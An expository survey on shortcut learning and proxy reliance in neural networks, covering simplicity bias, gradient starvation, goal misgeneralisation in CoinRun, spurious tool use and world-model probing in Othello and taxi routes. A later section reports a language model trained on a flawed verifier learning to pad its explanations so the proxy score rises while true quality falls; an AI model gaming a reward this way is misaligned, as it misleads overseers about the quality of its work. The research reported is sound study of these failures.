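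Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, on tasks where the cause determines the label, linear classifiers don't rely on the proxy if neither skew is present. They don't claim this for deep networks on harder tasks, where they expect other kinds of failure too.

### Simple features first

In the cases so far, the cause was as simple to use as the proxy. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when the cause is harder to use than the proxy. It counts a feature as simpler if the best classifier based on it needs fewer straight pieces. For a *linear* feature, one cut-off separates the classes. For a *slab* feature, the classes alternate in bands along a line, so a network has to learn several cut-offs.

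Shuffling a feature's values among the examples and measuring performance again shows whether a trained network used that feature. In one data set, a single linear feature and 249 slab features each predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network to guessing, while shuffling all 249 slab features made no difference. The same pattern appeared with pictures that had a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. The networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

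In the most telling experiment, the simple linear feature allowed only 95% accuracy, while each of the slab features allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the linear feature, scoring about 95% on new examples and about 50% when the researchers shuffled that feature. Networks of the same sizes reached 100% when the linear feature was absent. Minimising average error favoured the slab features, so the preference for the simple one must come from how training searches for a solution.

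This *simplicity bias* explains reliance on proxies only where the proxy is simpler than the cause. When the cause is the simplest feature, the same bias helps the network learn it. Shah and colleagues suggest that the proxy is usually simpler in practice, but they don't establish this. Their definition of simplicity also works best for artificial data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work had no general and rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one for networks with a single hidden layer.

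### How learning one feature stops another

The fading pull in the two-weight example also explains how a network can fail to learn a useful feature at all. An example with a margin of 5 has a pull of 0.0067, about a seventy-fifth of its initial pull. If one feature alone has given most examples a margin that large, those examples contribute very little to learning any other feature.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) define this effect precisely in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where common features slowed the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that in a two-class task with two coupled features, the stronger starves the weaker. Their proof treats the network as linear in its weights, which is a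 good approximation only for very wide networks.

Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking crescents of points. It learned a curved boundary that used both directions. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the crescents, the network used only the horizontal direction, leaving many points very close to its boundary. Longer training and several standard adjustments did not restore the curved boundary. They note that starvation can be useful if the dominant feature remains reliable, because it can stop a network from learning weak features that would cause it to overfit.

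*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a more recent theorem for an ordinary network, without the linear approximation. The label depends on whether two switches are set differently, and neither switch alone is informative. A third switch, the proxy, agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of examples, and the remaining switches are noise.

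The network's responses to the proxy and to the true pattern both grow exponentially at first, but the response to the proxy gets a much larger initial push because the proxy correlates with the label by itself. Its growth gives most examples a large margin, which suppresses learning of the true pattern. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions to the proxy are rare enough, the network ends up almost always right when the proxy is right and almost always wrong when the proxy is wrong. This happens even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the true pattern if the proxy were absent.

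The proof requires the share of exceptions, λ, to shrink towards zero as the number of switches grows. In simulations where the share was fixed and large enough, the network did later learn the true pattern, using separate units from those that followed the proxy. In a simplified calculation for one unit, the true pattern's growth rate is 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is 0.40 with 10% exceptions, 0.09 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%.

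These results support both simplicity bias and starvation, but they contradict the idea that a network finishes learning the proxy before it starts on the cause, or discards the proxy afterwards. They also make it puzzling that Shah and colleagues' networks never learned the slab features, even though 5% of their examples were exceptions. Memorisation may be the reason. Those networks got more than 98% of their training examples right, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions, which then stopped driving further learning. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network could not memorise exceptions because it received new examples at every step.

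### Equal scores, different rules

D'Amour and colleagues found that two networks trained in the same way often have different faults. All of the accounts above predict a systematic preference, which should give both networks the same faults. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many predictors that score equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere.

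Even when a model has the right causal form, the data may not determine its parameters. In an epidemic model, for example, infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and *D* is the number of days they stay infectious. The rate is 0.25 if β is 1.25 and *D* is 1, but also if β is 0.35 and *D* is 10. Early case counts can't distinguish these two diseases, but at the peak about 2% of the population would be infected with the first and about 36% with the second.

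The *random seed*, which fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training, can determine which correlations a neural network learns to rely on. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. Their accuracy on standard photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

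In another experiment, they trained five copies of the language model BERT from different seeds, then trained each copy 20 separate times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. In the test sentences, grammar and context settled the answer, but a model could also rely on a proxy, whether a profession is mostly male or female. All the models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. The correlation between a model's gender preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and had almost no relation to the model's test score.

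Every model's preferences were correlated with gender to some extent, so chance seems to have affected how much each model relied on the proxy rather than whether it did. This is compatible with the earlier accounts, because a large difference in simplicity, as in Shah and colleagues' data, may produce the same preference in every run, while a smaller difference may let the random seed have more effect.

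### Reinforcement learning and language models

Reinforcement learning usually maximises average reward, so a strategy that fails only in rare cases loses little reward. Suppose a robot learns to fetch parcels in simulated buildings, and the parcel is beside the door in 99% of them. A robot that always goes to the door earns 99% of the best possible reward, so training that stops at that level may produce this behaviour. If parcels are usually elsewhere in real buildings, the robot will still walk competently to the door. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, the competent pursuit of a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

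*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that this can happen when training approximately maximises average value, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. If a parcel is worth 1, the door-seeking robot's average regret is only 0.01, but its regret is 1 in a building where the parcel is elsewhere. Minimising the largest regret therefore helps only if training can include such a building. In the paper's experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than average-based training, though they did not always find the policy the theory predicts.

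The strength of the correlation matters for language models too. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train tool-calling models on prompts with a cue that tended to accompany one kind of task. The cue led models to search unnecessarily on maths problems when it matched the task in at least 80% of training examples, but had little effect at 70% or below. The two-weight example also has a threshold, since a proxy of size *B* that is right with probability *p* produces errors after the first step only if (2*p* − 1)*B*² is greater than 1. If *B* is 1.41, *p* must be above 75%. The resemblance may be a coincidence, and the paper leaves open whether its threshold holds for other cues and larger training runs.

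*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes an effect that the older accounts don't cover. It examines language models rewarded at random, for correct formatting alone, or even for wrong answers. Such rewards give a model no reliable information about which answers are right. The paper hypothesises that they activate answers the model had memorised from test questions in its earlier training data. As evidence, it reports that the answers became more predictable to the model while the questions became less so. If the hypothesis is right, reinforcement learning can bring out a shortcut that the rewards did not teach.

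The other paper, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), examines why language models learn features that don't help predict the next word or word fragment. Part of its explanation is that a model reuses its internal state at one position when it predicts later text, so errors in those later predictions also shape that state during training. A feature can therefore develop without being immediately useful, which makes next-word prediction a less narrow objective than it sounds. But the feature still only has to help predict later text, which a proxy can also do.

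## Experiments with planted proxies

Most datasets contain many correlations, so a network's mistakes seldom show which ones it relies on. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a correlation themselves. They train a system on examples where a chosen feature accompanies the right answer, test it on examples where the feature doesn't, and compare the scores. Pfungst made a similar comparison when he tested the horse Clever Hans with questioners who knew the answer and questioners who didn't.

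Good experiments include a comparison that isolates the proxy's effect, because a lower score alone may be partly due to harder test examples. Some compare scores on the same questions with and without the proxy. Others compare the trained system's score with the score a system would get by following only the proxy.

### Texture and background in photographs

In ordinary photographs, an animal's shape and skin texture go together. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) describes an experiment that separated them, using a program that repaints one picture in the texture of another. Given a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet photographs, assigned a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant" and most of the rest to a lemur and a black swan. People usually classified such pictures by shape.

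Geirhos and Michaelis then trained the same kind of network on repainted photographs, in which texture no longer indicated the class. This time it learned to use shape, so the network's design had not forced it to rely on texture.

These results are for networks from 2018. In 2023, Google researchers reported that ViT-22B, an image model with 22 billion parameters, chose shape over texture 87% of the time when the two conflicted, compared with 96% for people and 20% to 30% for most earlier networks.

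Texture may not count as a proxy, since an elephant's skin is part of the elephant. Backgrounds are a clearer case. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) used a dataset called Waterbirds, in which a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Each image combines a bird from one set of photographs with a background from another. In the training images, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background, water or land.

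| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A network that used only the background would get every picture right in two of these groups and every picture wrong in the other two, while one that used only the bird would do about equally well in all four. Ordinary training produces something in between. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), networks scored 98.1% when the test groups had the same proportions as in training, 88.1% when all four groups counted equally, and 70.7% on the worst group. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports 60% for the minority group.

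The overall score barely reflects the problem because the mismatched pictures are rare. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training collection, so getting 30% of them wrong would lower a network's score by only about a third of a percentage point.

Researchers still use Waterbirds, though some of its labels were wrong and a corrected version now exists. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species appeared in the minority group. Most of the training methods it compared then did noticeably worse on the group they handled worst, even though the backgrounds were no more misleading than before. Tests on unusual backgrounds had not revealed that the networks also depended on the mix of species.

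### Learning to drive by imitation

A system that acts can break the correlation through its own actions, whereas researchers working with photographs have to break it on purpose. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) studied programs that learn from recordings to copy an expert, by predicting what the expert did in each situation. In the standard example, a program has to learn when to brake a car from recordings that show the road and a dashboard with a brake light.

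*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains the correlation by a common cause. A hazard on the road makes the expert brake, which turns on the light. Braking lasts longer than an instant, so a light that is on now predicts that the expert will still be braking a moment later.

Suppose the camera records ten frames a second and the driver brakes for two seconds out of every forty. A program that brakes exactly when the light is on will be wrong in only two frames out of 400, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so its accuracy is 99.5%. A program that looks for pedestrians and gets 98% of frames right would score lower on the recordings. But when the first program drives the car, the light shows what the program has just done. The light is off, so the program doesn't brake, and the light stays off.

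*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that the better program decides whether to brake based on the pedestrian. Covering the dashboard would give the learner less information but force it to rely on the view of the road. De Haan and colleagues found that more information made imitators worse in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving.

Like the head movements of Clever Hans's questioners, the light conveys information from someone who can see what matters. Once the expert leaves, it gives the program no new information.

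### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so reaching the right end always meant getting the coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

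An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. To allow for this, in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained agent with a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right. On 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, the agent got the coin 59.1% of the time and the crude program 55.5%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small lead may come from being better at staying alive. In one level, the agent missed the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin visible behind it.

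Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents pursue the coin much more often in the test, and doing it in more levels helped further.

The penalty for ignoring the coin during that training must have been small. By Armstrong and colleagues' figures, an agent that ignores the coin still gets it in about 59% of random levels. If 2% of levels are random, the agent misses the reward in only about 0.8% of all levels (41% of 2%). This suggests that a few exceptions to a proxy can be enough to train an agent not to rely on it, although rare exceptions don't always work so well. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they instead varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agents still used location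 as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

Exceptions also can't help if nobody thinks to include them. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The training levels had not favoured colour over shape, and someone who wanted the agent to find lines would have discovered its preference for yellow only by changing the line's colour.

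In these games the reward was correct throughout training. The agent received it only for getting the coin, so an engineer who checked the reward would have found no mistake.

### Whether these agents have goals

Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent that has learned the wrong goal from one that fails to cope. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing a reward with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule for what to do in each position. If the path is more probable under the first explanation and the agent still earns little reward, they call it goal misgeneralisation.

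In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that each of two policies was goal-directed. It was 0.9999 for a policy that kept going to where the goal had been in training, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. They accept that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, which seriously limits its use for determining what a large network is doing.

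Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a broader definition that doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A model has a *capability* in some setting if engineers could quickly tune it to do the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does that task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation then occurs if, in the new setting,

- the model is capable of the intended task;
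- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

One of their examples is an agent that earns points by visiting coloured spheres in the right order. In training, a partner often showed it the order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and did worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe that it was losing points. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one spot. They don't count this second failure as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent no longer acted competently.

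Shah and colleagues say their definition of a goal doesn't require the model to represent the goal internally or to want anything. They apply it even to image classifiers. One classifier, trained only on wolves photographed in snow, called any animal in snow a wolf, and by their definition its goal was to detect snow. Someone who thinks having a goal involves planning, or caring about an outcome, could accept everything in the paper and still deny that any of these systems has a goal.

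There is some reason to say the CoinRun agent has a goal. It finds its way through levels it has never seen, taking a different route each time and ending up in the same place, which a memorised sequence of moves couldn't do.

Langosco and colleagues' results make it harder to say what their agent's goal is. The agent has an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there, and kept moving right. The critic and the actor had therefore learned different proxies.

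If the agent had been trying to reach the wall, it would probably have stopped there or come back. Its behaviour is equally consistent with a goal of getting as far right as possible and a habit of moving right. Calling the tendency a goal is useful if it helps predict what the agent will do in a new level. In CoinRun, knowing only that the agent keeps going right is nearly as useful for prediction.

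### Cues in a language model's prompts

*Spurious Tool Use* planted cues in the training questions of a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model could search the web or run code, and earned a reward for a correct final answer. Half of its 1,000 training questions were factual and half mathematical. In one version of the experiment, every factual question came with a line resembling a source label from a web index. In another, every factual question came with an instruction to put the answer between special tags.

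After training, the researchers gave the model the same maths problems with and without each cue. Searching the web doesn't help with these problems.

| Cue and problems | Searches without the cue | Searches with it | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source label, school maths | 0.9% | 40.1% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Source label, harder maths | 2.7% | 22.6% | 54.0% | 53.4% |
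| Answer tags, school maths | 0.0% | 9.5% | 93.4% | 81.6% |
| Answer tags, harder maths | 1.7% | 23.4% | 57.4% | 48.8% |

Before training, the model searched no more than 0.4% of the time when given either cue, so it learned the association during training. With the source label, its accuracy hardly changed because it could run an unnecessary search and still solve the problem, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the shortcut.

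The answer tags lowered accuracy. On school maths, accuracy fell by 11.8 percentage points while searches rose by only 9.5 points, so pointless searching can't fully explain the drop. The tags may have disrupted the model's reasoning in some other way, or chance may have played a part, since the researchers trained only one model for each cue.

They also added cues that suggested computer code to the maths questions in training. These had little effect on how often the model ran code for factual questions. The proposed explanation is that a model picks up a cue only for a tool it has learned to use well. During training, the model's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed roughly level on maths. The explanation is plausible, and if it holds more widely, improving a model's skill with a tool could make it more prone to such shortcuts. But the evidence comes from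 training runs of 30 steps on two kinds of task, only one of which the model improved at.

### Correlations already in the text

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) started from correlations already present in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A classifier has to label each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Pairs containing "never" are more often contradictions, probably because the people who wrote the examples found negation an easy way to contradict a sentence.

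Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose such patterns and kept ten that reliably accompanied one of the answers. They then had a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. If a classifier became less likely to give the associated answer, they concluded that it had relied on the pattern.

In tests of two older language models, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although this combination multiplied the odds of a contradiction by about ten. A strong correlation in the training data therefore doesn't prove that a model uses it.

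The two models also differed on HANS, a test made of sentence pairs that share many words but in which the first sentence often does not imply the second. BERT got about 52% right, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and RoBERTa got 74%. Both had learned from the same examples, so the difference must come from the models' design or their earlier training.

The rewriting method often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect of each pattern is an upper limit. When people checked 100 of the rewritten examples, the right answer had changed in six.

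Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 word patterns that correlated with praise or criticism in film reviews, and found that BERT relied on none of them. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a rewrite that removes "dreadful" has to keep the review negative, so it probably leaves or adds other negative words. A classifier that only counted negative words might give the same answer before and after the rewrite.

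### When the reward is the proxy

In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the agent learned something else. Engineers who train language models often can't measure what they want, so the reward itself is a proxy. If the score goes up, they may not know whether the model has improved or learned to exploit the score.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, made a task in which they could calculate both the proxy and the truth. A computer policy allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A language model has to name the features responsible for each decision. There are 124,416 combinations of features, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features determined any decision.

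The true reward penalises an explanation that leaves out relevant features or includes irrelevant ones. The proxy measures only whether the named features are *sufficient*, meaning that they would fix the decision whatever the other features were. Suppose three features settle a decision. An explanation that names exactly those three scores 1 on both measures. An explanation that names those three and five others is still sufficient, so it still scores 1 on the proxy. Its true reward falls to 0.55, the harmonic mean of the share of named features that are relevant (3/8) and the share of relevant features that are named (1).

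Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on each reward and tested it on policies it had not seen. Its true score was 0.731 before training and averaged 0.871 over two runs after training on the true reward. In the first run with the proxy, the proxy score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The number of features the model named rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in a second run.

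This failure occurred without any change in conditions. The training score already overrated padded explanations, so training made them more common. In the other experiments, an engineer could find the proxy by testing the system in new conditions, but here the trained model would look excellent in any test that used the same score.

Flawed scores didn't always do harm. A score based on a policy with a missing rule gave the wrong reward in many cases but mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones. Models trained on it did about as well as those trained on the true reward. A score based only on whether the explanation stated the right decision soon gave almost every explanation full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

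When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, two models and various settings, training on the sufficiency score gave a lower true result than training on the true reward in all ten runs. The loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. They tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it. They did not train any model above 4 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the largest systems is unknown.

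### Patterns that people cannot see

In all these experiments, a person decided in advance which feature was the proxy. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed why that can be difficult. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a network get it wrong. For example, an altered photograph of a cat may look unchanged to a person, while the network classifies it as a deer with high confidence. Many researchers had taken such errors as a sign that the network was responding to meaningless noise.

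Ilyas and colleagues tested that idea with a misleading training set. They altered each picture so that an existing network would assign it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the labels looked random. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got about 63% right, whereas guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

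Only the invisible alteration predicted the labels in the training set. Since the network then did well on real photographs, the same patterns must also occur there and correlate with the correct classes. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns *non-robust features* because they predict well but a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

A second training set made the conflict more direct by always giving each original class the same wrong label. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) explains that visible features therefore also predicted the labels. If every cat is labelled a deer, a network that learns from the visible cat will call real cats deer. A network trained on this set still got about 44% of ordinary photographs right, so it must have learned a good deal from the invisible patterns.

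These patterns are harder to call shortcuts because they hold up on new photographs from the same source, the usual test of whether a network has learned something real. Using them looks like cheating mainly because people can't see them. They are fragile, but that matters only if someone alters the pictures or conditions change.

Critics have questioned how much the finding explains. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples exploit a flaw in one particular network rather than a pattern in the data. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the network would be relying on real features of the animal, but on too small a part of it.

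*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested whether the patterns behind adversarial examples are useful to networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture. The patterns were much less useful to these networks than ordinary visible features were. The paper concludes that the patterns are shortcuts specific to one style of training.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner discussed what would settle the matter in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020). He thinks some of these patterns could be real features of the world that human perception misses. Others may be *artefacts*, which arise from the way an instrument processes its input. For example, lens flare can add a bright disc to a photograph of a building. There was no disc in front of the building, but the flare still reliably indicates where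 the sun was.

Usefulness can't distinguish the two, because an artefact can predict very well. Whether a pattern seems unnatural to people can't distinguish them either. Buckner connects this with a puzzle from Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. People expect the next one to be green, but it is hard to justify this without appealing to the categories they are used to. A network with different categories might extend different patterns to new cases.

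Buckner argues that researchers need to understand how networks produce artefacts, as photographers understand lenses. A photographer who knows that a flare comes from light scattering inside the lens can predict when it will appear and when a different camera would not show it. The comparison between styles of training is a step towards that understanding. It suggests that many of the invisible patterns are more like artefacts than undiscovered features of cats, but it isn't conclusive, because the researchers extracted the patterns with networks trained in the ordinary way, which may pick out the versions that work best for networks of that kind.

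### How common reliance on proxies is

An experiment with a planted proxy can prove that a system is able to rely on one, and can measure how much it does so under the chosen conditions. It can't show how often systems rely on proxies in practice, because the researchers choose a proxy they expect to work and usually make it accompany the right answer in 95% or 100% of training examples. *Spurious Tool Use* found that a weaker association may have little effect, and these experiments don't measure how many correlations in ordinary training data are strong enough.

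Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their examples provide little evidence of how likely goal misgeneralisation is, because they designed many of them to produce it. They suggest changing features that never varied during training, one at a time, and counting how many of the changes make a system pursue the wrong goal.

Ravuru and Srivastava's counts for BERT and RoBERTa are the closest here to such a rate. But the researchers had already selected patterns that strongly predicted an answer, and their method finds only patterns that a short piece of code can detect in the text. The counts would miss a classifier's reliance on the topic or style of a sentence.

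## Tests in worlds whose rules are known

In a board game or a simulated solar system, researchers know the rules and can calculate the exact state at every moment. Nobody has a complete description of the world behind film reviews or photographs, so researchers have to guess which patterns a network might be using there. When the rules are known, they can compare the exact state with a network's predictions, its handling of new tasks in the same world, and its internal activity. These comparisons have sometimes led researchers to opposite conclusions about the same kind of network.

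### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs already on the board, which may have changed several times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of the squares played and learned to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a second network, trained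 on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of 0.02%.

Li and colleagues looked for the board using *probes*, which are small models trained to predict a given quantity from a network's internal activity. Their best probe correctly classified a square as black, white or empty 98.3% of the time. The same kind of probe was right about 74% of the time on a network with random weights.

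A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the network's internal activity until the probe reported that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out, compared with 2.68 if the network had ignored the edit. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, which could not have appeared in training. This is good evidence that the network used its record of the board to predict moves.

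A *linear* probe, the simplest kind, only computes a weighted sum of the network's activity. Li and colleagues' linear probes were right about fewer than 80% of squares, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler explanation, which was that the network recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, not whether it was black or white. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine "mine or the opponent's" with whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't do that. A linear probe that classified squares as mine, the opponent's or empty was right up to 99.6% of the time. Nanda and colleagues could then change the network's moves just by adding a fixed pattern to its activity.

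The board did not explain everything the network did. A transformer processes its input in a series of layers. From about the middle of the game on, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board still changed the moves at that stage, so the network seems to have had more than one way of finding them.

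The basic result holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board and did so with very similar features.

### Bags of heuristics

Finding a correct representation of the board inside a network doesn't show how the network computes it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024 on Li and colleagues' network, describes many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is roughly that if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the player, but later layers usually correct the mistake.

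Other rules detect legal moves. Any of 1,036 disc patterns can make some move legal, and for about three quarters of them the researchers found individual neurons, the network's basic units, that detected the pattern almost perfectly. Some other neurons responded mainly to how many moves had been played. The move count is a proxy for legality, since corner squares are rarely legal early in a game but often legal later. The researchers' best guess is that the network contains only such rules, though they could not rule out that it also uses a more compact method.

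Readers who commented on the report doubted that this counts against the network. Replaying a game one move at a time can take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers, so it has to carry out many checks at once. Even a well-designed program would look like a pile of unrelated checks if someone rewrote it to run that way.

Language models also seem to do arithmetic by combining simple rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, solve problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced parts of the network's activity with activity from a different problem and looked for changes in the answer. For each operation, only about 200 neurons in each later layer mattered much. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable numerical pattern. One neuron, for example, was active when the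 result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of the numbers in that range.

No such rule gives the answer alone, but several together can. Suppose one neuron makes results from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for results from 130 to 165, and a third for numbers ending in 8. Only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models neither memorised the sums nor followed a general method like the one children learn at school.

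These rules describe relationships that always hold, unlike the correlations behind the proxies in earlier sections. The answer 158 is between 150 and 180 whatever else changes. A bag of heuristics can therefore track the truth for the inputs its rules cover, but it is less useful for other inputs. A rule about results near 165 doesn't help with seven-digit numbers, while a child who can carry and borrow can subtract numbers of any length.

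### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested transformers using only their outputs. They turned records of New York taxi rides into lists of directions, such as east, then north, and trained the transformers to predict the next turn. The true world was a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

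The networks' next turns were legal nearly 100% of the time, and their routes were usually the shortest. Probes also appeared to find the taxi's current location in the networks' internal activity. But the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the networks' outputs contained streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist. The networks also planned routes badly when detours forced them off course.

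Testing one move at a time can miss such faults because many different positions allow the same next move. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random has no model of the game, yet any column it picks is legal in more than 99% of positions because every column still has room.

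They therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes bring a taxi to the same intersection, the network should allow the same onward journeys after either route. If the routes end at different intersections, it should allow different journeys, even if the difference appears only several blocks later. The networks did poorly on both tests. On similar tests for Othello, a network trained on random games did well and one trained on championship games did badly. One likely reason is that expert players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain less information about the rules.

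Network depth also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi task with 48 layers instead of 12 and found that adding layers improved results substantially, while widening them hardly helped. Following a taxi requires many updates in sequence, and a deeper network can do more of them. Too few layers may therefore explain some of the original failure, though the networks Vafa and colleagues tested did have incoherent maps.

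### Orbits and inductive bias

Engineers increasingly train one large network and then adapt it to many tasks with a little further training, called *fine-tuning*. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked what such a network has learned about the world when it predicts well. They tested its *inductive bias*, the kinds of pattern it tends to adopt when the data fit several. For example, a physicist who sees a few measurements of a force would try explanations based on mass and distance. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should also use mass and distance to generalise from a few examples.

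In the main experiment, a transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the motion of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The network received the planets' positions at regular intervals and predicted the next ones. Its R², the share of the variation that its predictions accounted for, was above 0.9999. That alone proves little, because planets move only a short distance between observations. But the network's squared error one step ahead was also about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that repeated each planet's last position.

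Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force, which under Newton's law is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. They gave it 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our solar system, scaled so that the largest force in each orbit was 1. This scaling cancels out the masses, so a planet at twice its closest distance from the sun should have a force of a quarter. The network's predictions were still poor, although a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities predicted the forces well from the same examples.

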